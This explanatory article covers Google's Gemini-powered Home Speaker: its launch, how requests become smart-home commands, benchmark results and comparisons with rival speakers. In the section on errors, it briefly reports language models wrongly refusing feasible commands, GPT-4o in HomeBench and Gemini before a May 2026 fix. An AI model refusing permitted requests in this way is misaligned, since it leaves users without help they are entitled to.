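# The Google Home Speaker: choosing, setting up and testing Google's first speaker built for Gemini

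## What Google launched and what it replaces

The Google Home Speaker is a small, fabric-covered smart speaker that went on sale on June 25, 2026, for $99.99 in the United States. People talk to it to play music, set timers, check the weather, get answers to questions, and control lights and door locks connected to Google's home system. *Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini* (Chen and Alexander, 2026) introduces it as Google's first audio device built for Gemini, the company's family of large language models. Its voice assistant, Gemini for Home, replaces Google Assistant, which has run on Google's speakers since 2016.

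The Google Home Speaker is easy to confuse with two other Google products. The Google Home, released in 2016, was the company's first smart speaker, and the Google Home app manages a household's connected devices from a phone. A buyer needs the app to set up the new speaker.

### The basic terms

A smart speaker is a voice-controlled loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection. Users of the Google Home Speaker say the wake phrase, "Hey Google" or "OK Google", before a request to distinguish it from ordinary conversation. A switch mutes the microphones, and a ring of light at the base shows when the assistant is listening, working on an answer or replying.

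A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict which words come next, so it can interpret and write sentences nobody prepared in advance. On Google's speakers, this means that users no longer have to word a command in a particular way and that the assistant keeps track of what they just said, as the technology site 9to5Google explained when Google announced the change.

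Matter is a standard that lets smart-home devices from different brands work together. Amazon, Apple, Google and Samsung are among the companies behind it, according to Consumer Reports' *The Matter Smart Home Standard Is Finally Available*. Thread is a low-power wireless network in which devices relay signals to one another, according to BGR's *What Is A Thread Border Router*. A lock or motion sensor on Thread can run for years on one battery, and if one device fails, signals take another path.

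Matter devices can receive commands over Wi-Fi or Thread. Those that use Thread need a hub with a Thread border router, which connects the Thread network to the rest of the home network. Google's *How Matter & Thread Make Your Home More Helpful* lists the Google Home Speaker among the products with a border router built in. Google's previous speaker, the Nest Audio, doesn't have one, and Google lists it among the hubs for Matter devices that use only Wi-Fi. A household with a Thread door lock and no other border router could therefore use the new speaker to connect the lock to its home network.

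### From Nest Audio to the Google Home Speaker

Google began selling the Nest Audio online on October 5, 2020, also for $99.99. Google's *Made for music, the new Nest Audio is here* presented it mainly as a better way to play songs, 75 percent louder than the original Google Home and with 50 percent stronger bass. In March 2021, Google followed it with a new version of the Nest Hub, a speaker with a screen. Google then released no new speaker or smart display for five years, as Thurrott's *Google's New Home Speaker May Finally Get a Release Date Next Week* noted shortly before the Google Home Speaker launched.

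Google announced the replacement software first. On August 20, 2025, Anish Kattukaran, the chief product officer for Google's home products, introduced the new assistant in *Gemini for Home* and promised that early access, when people could opt in before the general release, would begin in October (Kattukaran, 2025). Google also teased a new speaker in August, at the launch of its Pixel 10 phones.

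Google formally announced the speaker on October 1, 2025, together with new cameras and a doorbell, and put the cameras and doorbell on sale that day. *Our newest Google Home devices are built for Gemini* (Noronha, 2025) lists a price of $99.99, 19 countries and a date of "Spring 2026" for the speaker.

Early access to the voice assistant began on October 28, 2025, only in English and only in the United States, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. It ran on speakers and displays that people already owned. Google told users at the start that the assistant would work on every one it had made since 2016, at no extra cost, and warned them to expect problems while the company worked on it. By June 2026, early access had reached 20 countries, the 19 on Noronha's list plus Mexico.

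Pre-orders for the speaker opened on June 17, 2026, and sales began on June 25. Thurrott reported on June 12 that the date had leaked through Best Buy Canada.

American buyers can choose Porcelain, Hazel, Jade or Berry. The last two are exclusive to the United States, a restriction absent from the October announcement. The speaker costs AU$199 in Australia and NZ$219 in New Zealand, and comes only in Hazel or Porcelain in both countries, according to Charlston (2026) in *Simplify your routine with the new Google Home Speaker*. Sales there also began on June 25, through Google's store and chains such as JB Hi-Fi and Harvey Norman.

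### Why Google rebuilt the assistant

Google says the old assistant could carry out simple commands but could not hold a conversation and seldom understood context. Google (2025) wrote in its introduction to the new range that the smart home had felt "transactional, not conversational" because the underlying AI was much less capable than what the company has now. *Gemini for Home*, a longer Google post from the same month, criticizes "rigid, specific commands" and lists three main uses in which the company expects the new assistant to do better: media, household coordination and device control.

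That post gives examples of what Gemini for Home is meant to do. Users of the old assistant would look up a recipe and read out each ingredient to add it to a shopping list. With Gemini for Home, they can ask for the ingredients for pad thai, and the assistant works out what they are after asking about portions or dietary restrictions. Someone who has forgotten a song's title can describe the film it comes from. Someone upstairs who is about to cook can ask for the lights by the stove, and the assistant should choose the kitchen lights downstairs. Users can also make exceptions in a command, such as asking it to turn off every light except those in the office, which Google says many users had requested.

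Chen and Alexander add examples of requests that the assistant has to break into parts. One request can contain several commands, such as dimming the kitchen lights, playing relaxing music and setting a 20-minute timer. Users can also correct themselves mid-sentence, asking for the coffee maker to be turned off and then changing that to on. The most demanding example is a question about the weather for a team's next baseball game. The assistant has to find out when and where the game is, then look up the forecast for that place and time, and an error at any step spoils the answer. Google chose these examples to sell the product, so they show what it wants the assistant to do but not how often the assistant succeeds.

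Akella (2025), in *Gemini for Home*, told outside developers that Google's Gemini project was a "foundational shift" that covered cameras and the Google Home app as well as speakers. For subscribers, a camera alert that used to say "person detected" can now describe a delivery driver leaving a package on the porch. Google launched the new range with a new subscription, Google Home Premium, which unlocks the more advanced features. eWeek's *Google Gemini Home Speaker Launches June 25 as $99.99 Smart-Home AI Hub* (2026) describes the speaker as both a smart-home hub and "a subscription play". The subscription gives Google a commercial motive alongside the technical one that its announcements emphasize.

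They also play down Google Assistant's problems. 9to5Google's *The Google Home Speaker's 'delay' isn't just a good thing*, an opinion piece from October 2025, says that the old assistant had been "crumbling" for years, partly because Google had turned its attention to Gemini. According to the article, voice commands often failed, and complaints grew until Google apologised and hinted that Gemini was coming. This is one editor's account and includes no count of failures. But it suggests that a household moving to Gemini for Home in 2026 should compare it with the recent Assistant, which may be worse than the one they remember from 2020.

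Google said it wanted the speaker to respond quickly and show more clearly what the assistant is doing. Noronha wrote that the device has custom processing for "faster, more fluid interactions", and that its light ring distinguishes between listening, thinking, reasoning and responding. This helps because the assistant may go silent while it works through several steps, leaving the user unsure whether it heard them. Google also wanted the speaker to project sound evenly in every direction, so that it could stand anywhere in a room, and to let users link two of them to a Google TV Streamer, the company's television box, for surround sound. Google made the casing with recycled materials and knitted the cover by a process that wastes less fabric.

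### Why the speaker came late

There were two waits, a long one that Google planned and a very short one that it apparently did not.

Google announced the speaker in October 2025 and promised it for spring 2026. Android Authority's *Google's new Home speaker promises a do-over* (2025) and SoundGuys' *Google's $99 Gemini Home Speaker is coming* (2025) both reported that the wait was because Google was putting Gemini on existing devices first. 9to5Google's opinion piece argued that this was the right order, because the new assistant was unfinished and a speaker sold in 2025 would have lacked features buyers expected. Early access let Google find the faults with the help of volunteers. The argument is persuasive up to a point, but the volunteers took on some risk, because Google did not let them return to Google Assistant afterwards.

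Kattukaran later told The Verge, in remarks repeated by eWeek, that Google had used the time to cut the delay on smart-home and basic media commands by up to 40%, fix over 2,500 reported faults and add at least 50 new features and refinements. These figures suggest that the assistant was a good deal better in June 2026 than when early users got it in October. But "up to 40%" is the best case, and without a starting time in seconds, buyers can't work out how long a lamp takes to come on. The number of repaired faults is also hard to judge without knowing how many remain. As eWeek reports his remarks, Kattukaran did not say that the need for any particular repair had delayed the speaker.

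Engadget's *The all-new Google Home speaker has finally arrived for $100* said the product had taken "a tiny bit longer than expected". By the astronomical calendar, pre-orders opened in spring and sales began four days after spring ended. Neither Chen and Alexander nor eWeek explains those four days.

### Four decisions for a household

A household can get Gemini for Home, the new assistant, without buying the Google Home Speaker. It runs on Google's older speakers and displays, and four of them (the Nest Audio, the second-generation Nest Mini, the second-generation Nest Hub and the Nest Hub Max) can also run Gemini Live, the subscription mode for open-ended conversation. Someone who owns a Nest Audio would be paying $99.99 for different sound, newer hardware and a Thread border router. A buyer without a smart speaker can also consider speakers from Amazon and Apple.

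Ordinary requests work without a subscription, but Gemini Live and the features that search or summarise camera footage require Google Home Premium, which starts at $10 a month.

For people who already have Google speakers at home, switching from Google Assistant to Gemini changes all the compatible devices in the household at once, and Google does not allow them to switch back. They can wait, but Schenck (2026) reported in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays in August* that Google will retire Google Assistant on home devices on August 2, 2027. Anyone who plans to keep using Google's speakers is therefore mostly deciding when to switch.

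The last test is reliability. eWeek says Google has to make the assistant more conversational without making routine commands less predictable. A person who mostly sets timers and turns off lights may gain little from an assistant that can plan a party, and would lose a lot if the lights came on only nine times in ten. A trial at home is more useful than a demonstration because the household's rooms, accents, devices and habits all affect the result. However, a family with older Google speakers cannot try the new assistant on just one of them, because the switch replaces the old assistant on all of them before the trial begins.

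## How the speaker turns a spoken request into an action

Chen and Alexander advertise the speaker with the example of someone cooking dinner who says "Hey Google", then asks it to dim the kitchen lights, play some relaxing music and set a 20-minute timer. The request involves three different tasks: controlling light bulbs, searching a music service and running a timer. Before the first bulb dims, the request has to travel from the speaker to Google's servers, and often then to the bulb maker's.

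### From the wake phrase to the reply

While the speaker is on standby, its microphones are on and it checks snippets of sound a few seconds long for the wake phrase. Google's *Data security and privacy on devices that work with Assistant* describes this process for the old assistant and adds that snippets without the phrase never reach Google. For Gemini for Home, Google says in its privacy hub that the assistant sends nothing while on standby. If so, the speaker itself must detect the wake phrase. A noise that resembles "Hey Google" can also activate it.

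After the wake phrase, the speaker sends the request to Google's servers. Google (2026) lists three far-field microphones, which pick up speech from across a room, and a processor with a neural processing unit (NPU), which runs small neural networks efficiently. Google does not say what the NPU does, but it may detect the wake phrase or separate a voice from background noise. It almost certainly does not run the main language model, because the speaker has only 1 GB of memory and large models need many times that. The assistant needs an internet connection, and Android Central's *I upgraded to the new Google Home Speaker for the AI* found less local processing than the reviewer had hoped for. According to *SCENIC* (2026), a paper on smart-home commands, recent assistants do their reasoning with large models in the cloud, while devices in the home mostly sense, communicate and pass on commands.

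Next, the system has to recognize the words. Google stores transcripts of what people say to Gemini for Home, so some part of the system turns speech into text. But Google does not explain in its privacy hub whether a separate program transcribes the speech first or Gemini works directly from the sound. If a separate program transcribes it, Gemini would receive any misheard word as if the user had said it.

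The system also has to detect when the user has finished speaking. The cook may pause after "kitchen lights", and if the assistant stops listening there, it misses the requests for music and a timer. Google (2026) wrote in its April release notes that the assistant now takes the user's talking speed into account when determining whether a request is over.

Gemini then has to find three commands in the sentence and fill in what the cook left out. The cook specified "20 minutes" but not how bright "dim" should be or which "relaxing" song to play. Google says it provides the assistant using the names of rooms and devices, the current status of each device, the household's automations and location, and anything users have asked the assistant to remember. Google does not say how much of this the model receives with each request.

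Choosing the right devices can be difficult. Google keeps a database called the Home Graph, which it describes to developers as a store of contextual data about the home and its devices. "Kitchen lights" should mean every light the user has assigned to the kitchen in the Google Home app, but Google was still correcting basic cases in March 2026. It changed the assistant so that "turn off the kitchen" would affect only the lights there, and so that a lamp named "Table Glow" would count as a light without having "light" in its name. The assistant can play music through the media services the user has linked in the app. The timer needs no outside company, although it is unclear from Google's specifications and privacy hub whether the speaker or a server counts down the 20 minutes.

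The system has to turn a spoken request into a structured command because a light bulb can't interpret a sentence. Google's *Intents*, a guide for device makers, calls this message EXECUTE. The message specifies an action and the devices that should carry it out. According to another Google developer guide, it usually goes from Google's cloud to the manufacturer's cloud, then to the device, either directly or through a hub. Google's *Query and execute* explains that one message can hold several commands for several devices, so a single message can control all six bulbs in a kitchen. Google also lets manufacturers support local handling, which can send the command to the device without going through the manufacturer's servers, but the spoken request still has to reach Google first.

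Google wrote these guides for Google Assistant. The final steps have probably changed little, since Gemini for Home controls the same kinds of devices, but the guides do not confirm this.

Once the lights have dimmed, the manufacturer's service reports their new brightness to Google. It should also report when someone uses the wall switch, so that the Home Graph matches the room. Otherwise, the assistant may tell the cook that a light is on when it is off. Finally, the speaker replies aloud. Google shortened many of these replies in March 2026. Someone who sets an alarm now hears "Alarm set for 9 AM" instead of a full sentence saying that the alarm was created. Google's specifications don't show whether the speaker or a server produces the voice.

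### What the language model replaced

Google Assistant could already turn speech into text and send commands to bulbs. Gemini mainly changes the step in between, where the system works out what the user wants.

Under the older design, each device had a type, such as a light, and a set of traits, such as adjustable brightness. Google told developers that the device type determines which "grammar" Assistant uses. A grammar here is a set of sentence patterns with gaps. If a request fits the pattern "set [device] to [number] percent", the software fills the gaps and produces a fixed command. Assistant was more flexible than this simplified example suggests, because it used natural-language processing and accepted many wordings, but it was much less flexible than a language model. Android Authority reported that users had to remember exact device names or phrases.

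A language model generates a suitable command from the request and the available information about the home, so it doesn't need a pattern for each request. A smart bulb still needs a precise command from a fixed set, but people can ask for that command in many more ways.

Sentence patterns and language models handle exceptions differently. Suppose someone asks for all the lights to go off except a bedside lamp. With sentence patterns, a developer has to plan for the word "except" and the different places it might appear in a sentence. A language model has learned from many examples how "except" changes the meaning of the words around it. Given a list of the lights, it can leave the lamp on whether the user says "except", "but not" or "apart from".

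### What users can ask without a subscription

The abilities below are free, according to Google.

The kitchen request contains several commands. In late May 2026 Google expanded the range of actions that people can combine, and gave the example of a one-sentence request to lower the blinds, dim the lights, set a timer and play a podcast.

Users can also correct themselves, as in Chen and Alexander's coffee maker example. Software that matches known patterns could find a complete command in the first half of that sentence and turn the machine off. A language model can use the whole sentence, in which "I meant" cancels the earlier words. This only works if the system waits for the correction, so it again has to judge when the user has finished speaking.

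A user can try a multi-step request by asking for an alarm at the start of a particular football match. If the assistant looks up the wrong match, it will still set an alarm, but for the wrong time. The user can catch the mistake by listening for the time in the reply.

Short-term context lets people avoid repeating what they just said. Someone can ask how much time is left on a timer and, a few minutes later, ask "how about now?" The second question is unclear on its own, but a language model can answer it if the software also supplies the earlier exchange.

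Continued Conversation lets users follow up without repeating the wake phrase, "Hey Google". After a reply, the microphone stays open for a few seconds and the lights pulse. A user who has asked about the weather can then say "How about in Seattle?" Google launched this version on April 21, 2026, in every language that Gemini for Home supports, whereas the old assistant offered it only in US English. Users have to turn the feature on in the app, and it then works for everyone in the home, including guests.

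The assistant keeps short-term context even when Continued Conversation is off. In Android Authority's example, someone asks why a dishwasher isn't draining, then says "Hey Google" again and reports that the filter looks fine. The assistant still connects the filter to the dishwasher. Continued Conversation removes the need to repeat "Hey Google", but the assistant may also pick up other family members' conversation. Google says it has improved how the software separates household chatter from requests. People who mostly give single commands in a noisy kitchen may prefer to leave the setting off.

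### Why the assistant can get simple requests wrong

The same request can get a different answer on a different day. Products often choose among a language model's likely next words with some randomness, the earlier conversation or the state of the devices may have changed, and Google replaces the models from time to time. Variety is welcome in a request for relaxing music, but less so if "dim" means 20 percent brightness one evening and 40 percent the next. Google warns in its specifications that "results may vary" and tells users in its privacy hub to double-check responses.

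Other errors are more serious. In *HomeBench*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied the mistakes that OpenAI's GPT-4o made when it controlled simulated homes. In one case, the user asked for a stronger setting on the air purifier in the storage room, and GPT-4o produced a command for it even though that room had no air purifier. In another, the user asked to lower a media player's volume by 3 from 28, and GPT-4o set it to 20 instead of 25. The researchers attributed both errors to the model not using information it had been given, and found errors of this kind in 43% of the cases they analyzed.

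GPT-4o also rejected commands that it could have carried out. For example, when a user asked for 50 percent brightness from a bedroom light that was off, the model treated the request as impossible. Such mistakes appeared in 28% of the cases, though one case could contain several types of error. Gemini had a similar problem. On May 27, 2026, Google said it had reduced how often Gemini wrongly claimed that it couldn't play music or control lights.

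These errors follow from the way a language model works. It can generate a plausible refusal as easily as a plausible command, and neither has to match the devices in the house. Ordinary software can catch some mistakes by checking that a device exists and has the right function before sending a command. A mistaken refusal is harder to catch because there is no command to check. Making the model more cautious would lead it to invent fewer devices but could also make it refuse more reasonable requests. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (2026) therefore gives assistants credit for rejecting impossible commands and penalizes them for asking unnecessary questions when the request is clear.

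### What changed with Gemini 3.1

On May 5, 2026, Google announced that it had moved Gemini for Home to Gemini 3.1, which it called its most advanced model yet. The speaker went on sale seven weeks later, so its buyers never used it with the earlier model.

The main improvement Google described was in handling requests with several steps. A user can now ask the assistant, in one sentence, to add the ingredients for paella to a shopping list and remove the spices from a pantry list. The assistant has to identify the ingredients and make the right change to each list. Google also said that the assistant had become better at recognizing similar list names, so it would create fewer duplicates, and at handling recurring and all-day calendar events. Users could ask it to move a workout back an hour. Google fixed a fault that had confused AM and PM in alarms.

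Most of these examples concern lists, calendars and alarms. A household that mainly controls lights might notice less difference, although Google said smart-home requests could also be more complex. The announcement doesn't give error rates from before and after the change or specify which version of Gemini 3.1 the assistant uses. The assistant may use more than one model. In March, Google had separately moved the assistant's answers to factual questions to "more recent Gemini Models", and in April it gave the assistant more "thinking capabilities" for notes and lists.

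### What HomeBench found

Li and colleagues built HomeBench to test how well language models turn written requests into commands. They simulated 100 homes, each with at least 47 devices whose functions were like those on real smart-home platforms. They listed the commands that would work in each home and had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write a natural request for each command.

For the invalid instructions, the researchers picked devices that weren't in the room, or functions that a device didn't have, and had GPT-3.5 write requests for them. The correct response to these requests was an error message. For instructions about several devices, they drew commands at random from the possible ones, the impossible ones or both. They checked a tenth of the instructions from each home to make sure the language was clear and the request matched the command. The full set contains more than 170,000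 instructions, including 17,366 for testing.

The study tested 13 models, first with only the request and a description of the home, then with four worked examples added. The table gives the percentage of requests each model handled correctly with the examples. A request counts as correct only if every command is right.

| Model | One valid command | One invalid command | Several valid | Several invalid | Mixed | All |
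|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 68 | 2 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 14 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Gemma2-9B | 60 | 22 | 33 | 3 | 2 | 31 |
| Gemma2-27B | 79 | 11 | 48 | 1 | 1 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82 | 36 | 51 | 6 | 3 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80 | 59 | 55 | 11 | 5 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 77 | 69 | 45 | 3 | 5 | 56 |
| QwQ-32B | 68 | 79 | 36 | 66 | 19 | 60 |
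| GPT-4o | 74 | 87 | 46 | 62 | 23 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 84 | 46 | 66 | 28 | 68 |
| o1-mini | 75 | 87 | 53 | 79 | 32 | 69 |
| o3-mini | 84 | 88 | 58 | 64 | 38 | 74 |

Even the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, failed on about one in six single, valid commands. Its lower scores on longer requests are roughly what you would expect if each added command carried the same risk of error. Requests with several valid commands contained three on average, like the one in the kitchen. A model that gets each command right 84% of the time will get all three right about 59% of the time, and o3-mini scored 58%. Mixed requests contained about six commands, which explains much of the drop to 38%.

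The worked examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on requests with several invalid commands from 0% to 62%. The researchers also tried to shorten the description of the home by supplying only the rooms that seemed relevant to a request, but their search returned nothing useful for about three quarters of single-device instructions. A company that builds a speaker has to solve these problems whichever model it uses, so scores for a model alone can't predict how the finished product will behave.

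All 13 models are now old, and none is a Gemini model. (Gemma is a separate family of Google models that people can download.) HomeBench didn't test any speakers, including the Google Home Speaker. Its instructions are in written English, so microphones, accents and background noise don't affect the results, and it contains far more impossible requests than most families would make. Some failures were formatting errors, such as misplaced quotation marks, which a finished product could correct automatically.

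Newer models do better on parts of the benchmark. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on requests with more than one command. DeepSeek-V4-Pro handled 75% of the valid requests and 84% of the invalid ones. GLM-5.3 scored 71% and 65%, and Qwen3.8-Max 54% and 85%. The best scores came from a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, after the researchers trained it for the task and adapted the software around it. Its score on valid requests rose from 11% to 76%, and it reached 85% on invalid ones. It is effectively level with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on valid requests, leading by one instruction out of 245. The rise from 11% matters much more, because it suggests that a small model with good preparation can match a large one at this job. Both models still failed on about a quarter of valid requests.

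Progress on mixed requests is harder to judge. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested six models on 250 mixed requests and reported F1 scores, which give partial credit. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's commands that were correct) with recall (the share of the necessary commands that it produced). If the assistant dimmed the lights and played music but didn't set the timer, its precision would be 100% and its recall 67%, for an F1 of 80%, but its success rate on that request would be zero.

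GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss-120b and Grok 4.1 each had an F1 score of about 86%, against 34% for Gemma-2-27B. With better instructions, Grok reached 90%. F1 scores can be much higher than success rates like those in the table. In 2025, o3-mini also had an F1 of 86% on mixed requests, but it got only 38% of them completely right. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez don't report success rates, so their results don't show how often the newer models would leave a user with something to fix.

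The closest evidence on Gemini 3.1 comes from a different test. *SMH-Bench* (2026), by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and four universities, tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes, checking whether the right devices had changed and the others had stayed as they were. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, at 84% or 85% depending on the test setting, and Gemini 3.1 Flash averaged 74% or 76%. The Pro model succeeded on 94% or 95% of simple commands and on 81% or 84% of those that involved several devices or conditions. It was weakest at setting up automations, such as turning on the hallway lights whenever a sensor detects motion, where it succeeded at most 71% of the time. Across the models, performance fell as homes became more complex, and the largest had 135 devices, so a flat with a few clearly named lights is much easier for an assistant to handle.

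## Choosing the device: sound, hardware and rival speakers

The Google Home Speaker is about the size of a grapefruit, 107 mm wide and 86 mm high. Google's older speakers can run the same assistant, so a buyer pays $99.99 mainly for the hardware. Its value depends a good deal on which speaker, if any, the household already owns.

### What the specifications mean

The table sets Google's specifications for the new speaker beside those for the two it replaces.

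| | Google Home Speaker | Nest Audio | Nest Mini (2nd generation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 107 mm wide, 86 mm high | 124 mm wide, 175 mm high, 78 mm deep | 98 mm wide, 42 mm high |
| Weight | 408 g | 1.2 kg | 181 g |
| Drivers | One 58 mm full-range | 75 mm woofer, 19 mm tweeter | One 40 mm |
| Far-field microphones | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Processor | Four cores, 2.0 GHz, with NPU | Four cores, 1.8 GHz, with machine-learning engine | Four cores, 1.4 GHz, with machine-learning engine |
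| Wi-Fi | Wi-Fi 6 | Wi-Fi 5 | Wi-Fi 5 |
| Bluetooth | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Thread border router | Yes | No | No |
| Power cable | Fixed | Detachable | Detachable |

A driver is the part of a loudspeaker that moves the air. The new speaker has only one, with a 58 mm cone that has to play both bass guitar and cymbals. This is a compromise, because deep notes need a large cone and the highest notes sound better from a small, light one. The Nest Audio has two drivers, a woofer for low notes and a tweeter for high ones.

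The drivers differ more in area than in diameter. The new speaker's 58 mm driver has 2.1 times the area of the Nest Mini's 40 mm one, which is probably how Google arrived at the "2x larger driver" that the Android news site Droid Life reported in its comparison of the two. The Nest Audio's woofer has about 1.7 times the area of the new speaker's driver. Bass also depends on how far the cone travels and how much air the case holds, and the Nest Audio has the bigger case.

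Each of the three speakers has three microphones. Software can compare when a sound reaches each microphone and use the differences to pick out a voice from the music.

The processor is faster than the Nest Audio's, but Gemini runs on Google's servers, so a faster chip can only reduce the delay within the speaker itself. Android Central's reviewer got most answers about lights and weather in around a second, generally sooner than from the other Google speakers in the house, although some simple requests took far longer. The speaker's 1 GB of memory and 4 GB of storage matter little to a buyer, because it streams music instead of storing it.

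Wi-Fi 6 helps a router serve many devices at once, which is useful in a home full of connected cameras and bulbs. It won't improve the sound, because a music stream uses a tiny part of even old Wi-Fi's capacity. Bluetooth plays audio straight from a phone.

Owners of a second-generation Nest Hub or a Nest Hub Max may already have a Thread border router, because Google's specifications for both displays include the type of radio that Thread uses. They should check before buying a speaker just for that function.

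The power cable, which is 1.5 meters long and permanently attached to the speaker, is a step backward. Android Central's reviewer pointed out that when the cable breaks, the owner will have to splice it or throw the speaker away. The wall adapter is a separate USB-C part, so it is easy to replace. The speaker has no battery, and Google lists no socket for a turntable or other wired source.

### What RTINGS measured

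RTINGS, which tests consumer electronics in its own lab, published its *Google Home Speaker Speaker Review* on August 27, 2026. RTINGS uses a standard set of tests, so its results are easier to compare than the impressions of reviewers who listen to different songs in different rooms.

The lab tests frequency response by measuring how loudly a speaker plays each pitch, from the lowest bass to the highest treble. An accurate speaker doesn't exaggerate some notes and lose others. The lab tests directivity by comparing the sound from different angles. It also measures how loud the speaker gets and how much it reduces the difference between loud and quiet passages at full volume. The written verdicts are free, but seeing the figures requires a paid membership.

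The verdict on music was "passable". The speaker produces little low bass, so big kick drums lose their punch, and some of the treble is missing, which dulls cymbals. The midrange, which carries voices, is mostly well balanced, though a boost in its upper part can make singers sound a little nasal. Owners can adjust bass and treble in the app, which may brighten the cymbals, but a small driver can't play very deep notes loudly at any setting.

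The speaker also mixes stereo recordings down to one channel, so guitars on the left and right of a song come from the same spot. RTINGS found that it doesn't get very loud and rated it "okay" for podcasts and "disappointing" for films.

The speaker's best result for sound was in directivity, which RTINGS called "amazing", so people on opposite sides of a kitchen island should hear nearly the same thing. The microphones also did very well, picking up commands from across a noisy room.

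RTINGS also compared the speaker with the Nest Audio. The older model sounds more balanced before any adjustment, with more treble, and gets slightly louder. RTINGS still prefers the new speaker for most uses because of its microphones, smaller size, more even sound around the room and closer integration with Gemini. The more even sound is the only one of those reasons that concerns sound quality, and it matters less to someone who always listens from the same place, so the Nest Audio is probably still the better music speaker for that person.

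### What reviewers heard

The listening reviews are more favorable. Engadget's *Google Home Speaker review* gave the speaker 8 out of 10 and found it good enough to fill a small or medium-sized room. Android Central's reviewer called the sound quality "downright impressive", and *Google Home Speaker (2026) review* (Aly, 2026) described the output as "surprisingly punchy".

That last phrase seems to contradict RTINGS, which found that kick drums lacked punch. Much of the disagreement may come from different expectations. A reviewer who expects little from a small $100 speaker can find its bass surprising, even if it is weak beside that of larger speakers. Android Central's reviewer admitted to not being much of an audiophile and was mainly comparing the speaker with the Nest Minis around the house.

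Reviewers largely agree on how the new model compares with Google's older speakers. Engadget called it a "massive upgrade" over the Nest Mini for anyone who cares about audio, but a step back from the Nest Audio because it lacks the tweeter and the larger woofer. Its reviewer no longer had a Nest Mini and made that comparison from memory. But Android Central's reviewer, who had several, also heard a notable improvement, and the difference in driver size makes an improvement very likely. Google claims the new speaker's bass is 2.5 times stronger than the Nest Mini's.

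Droid Life reported that when Google was asked at a press briefing how the speaker sounded, the company placed it near the Nest Audio and above the Nest Mini.

### One price instead of two

The Google Home Speaker replaces the Nest Audio and the Nest Mini, which Google used to sell for $99 and $49. Engadget noted that the lowest price in Google's current range is now twice what it was.

The higher price makes little difference for a living room but matters a lot to a household that wants a speaker in every room, since three Nest Minis cost $147 and three of the new speakers cost $300. The extra money buys better sound, which is of little use in a hallway where people only ask about the weather. RTINGS considers the Nest Mini perfectly adequate for people who want a small speaker and don't need the newer features, so anyone who already has one in a hallway or bathroom can leave it there.

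### The Echo Dot Max and the HomePod mini 2

Amazon announced the Echo Dot Max in September 2025 as a $100 speaker for Alexa+, its assistant based on language models, as Engadget's *Amazon's new Echo Dot Max is a smart speaker built for Alexa+* (2025) reported. Apple's competing speaker, the HomePod mini 2, went on sale on October 30, 2026, according to *Apple updates the HomePod mini with more audio features and new colors* (Steele, 2026).

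| | Google Home Speaker | Amazon Echo Dot Max | Apple HomePod mini 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US price | $99.99 | About $100 | $149 |
| Size | 107 mm wide, 86 mm high | 108 mm wide, 99 mm high | 98 mm wide, 84 mm high |
| Drivers | One 58 mm full-range | 64 mm woofer, 20 mm tweeter | One full-range, two passive radiators |
| Sound | Little low bass, some treble missing, very even around the room | Little low bass, slight boost higher in the bass | Probably quieter than Google's, with less bass |
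| Wi-Fi and Bluetooth | Wi-Fi 6, Bluetooth 5.4 | Wi-Fi 6E, Bluetooth 5.3 | Wi-Fi 6E, Bluetooth 6 |
| Home standards | Matter, Thread | Matter, Thread, Zigbee | Matter, Thread, Apple's HomeKit |
| Assistant in December 2026 | Gemini for Home | Alexa or Alexa+ | Siri, with Siri AI to follow |
| Cost of the assistant | Free, with extra features from $10 a month | Alexa free; Alexa+ $19.99 a month or included with Prime (terms announced in 2025) | No subscription, but needs an iPhone or iPad |

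The Echo Dot Max is the closest match to Google's speaker. Its woofer has about a fifth more area than Google's single driver, and it has a separate tweeter. Tom's Guide's *Amazon Echo Dot Max review* praised the audio for the price, while TechRadar's *Echo Dot Max review* found it impressive for the speaker's size but not good enough for audiophiles. Engadget's reviewer judged the Amazon and Google speakers comparable in sound, although the Echo's hardware suggests it should sound better.

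RTINGS's reviews don't show a clear winner for music between the Google Home Speaker and the Amazon Echo Dot Max. *Amazon Echo Dot Max Speaker Review* (2026), which uses the same version of the test method as the Google review, calls the Amazon speaker "acceptable" for music and also notes its lack of thump and rumble.

The more useful difference is Zigbee, an older low-power wireless standard found in many bulbs and sensors. Amazon advertises a built-in hub for Zigbee as well as Thread and Matter. Google lists no Zigbee radio for its speaker, so a household with Zigbee bulbs would need a separate hub to use them with Google's assistant. The Echo also has motion-sensing hardware, including ultrasound and Wi-Fi-based radar, which Amazon promotes for automations. The only sensors Google lists for its speaker are the touch controls on top.

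The HomePod mini 2 is harder to recommend at its present price. According to MacRumors' *HomePod mini 2*, it costs $149, while the original cost $99 until Apple raised the price to $129 in June 2026. Engadget's reviewer found Google's speaker significantly louder than the original HomePod mini, with stronger bass, but the review appeared before the HomePod mini 2 came out.

It may still hold. Jewiss (2026), in *HomePod Mini 2 Review*, replaced two of the original speakers with the new model for several weeks and reported that it has the same driver, passive radiators and sound-spreading waveguide as the 2020 version. Passive radiators are cones without motors that move with the air in the case and strengthen the bass. Hardy (2026), in *HomePod mini 2 offers a big step up from the original*, disagrees, describing richer bass and better sound. Both could be partly right, because the new chip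 adjusts the sound as it plays, which can make the same parts sound different. Without side-by-side measurements of the old and new speakers, a buyer shouldn't pay $149 in the hope of a large improvement.

Apple's *HomePod mini 2 Technical Specifications* lists Siri AI, a new version of Siri, among the speaker's features, but according to Jewiss, it hadn't arrived on the speaker as of December 4, 2026, and had no release date. In *Apple HomePod mini 2 review*, Steele (2026) called the speaker a necessary but underwhelming update, partly because Siri AI wasn't available yet.

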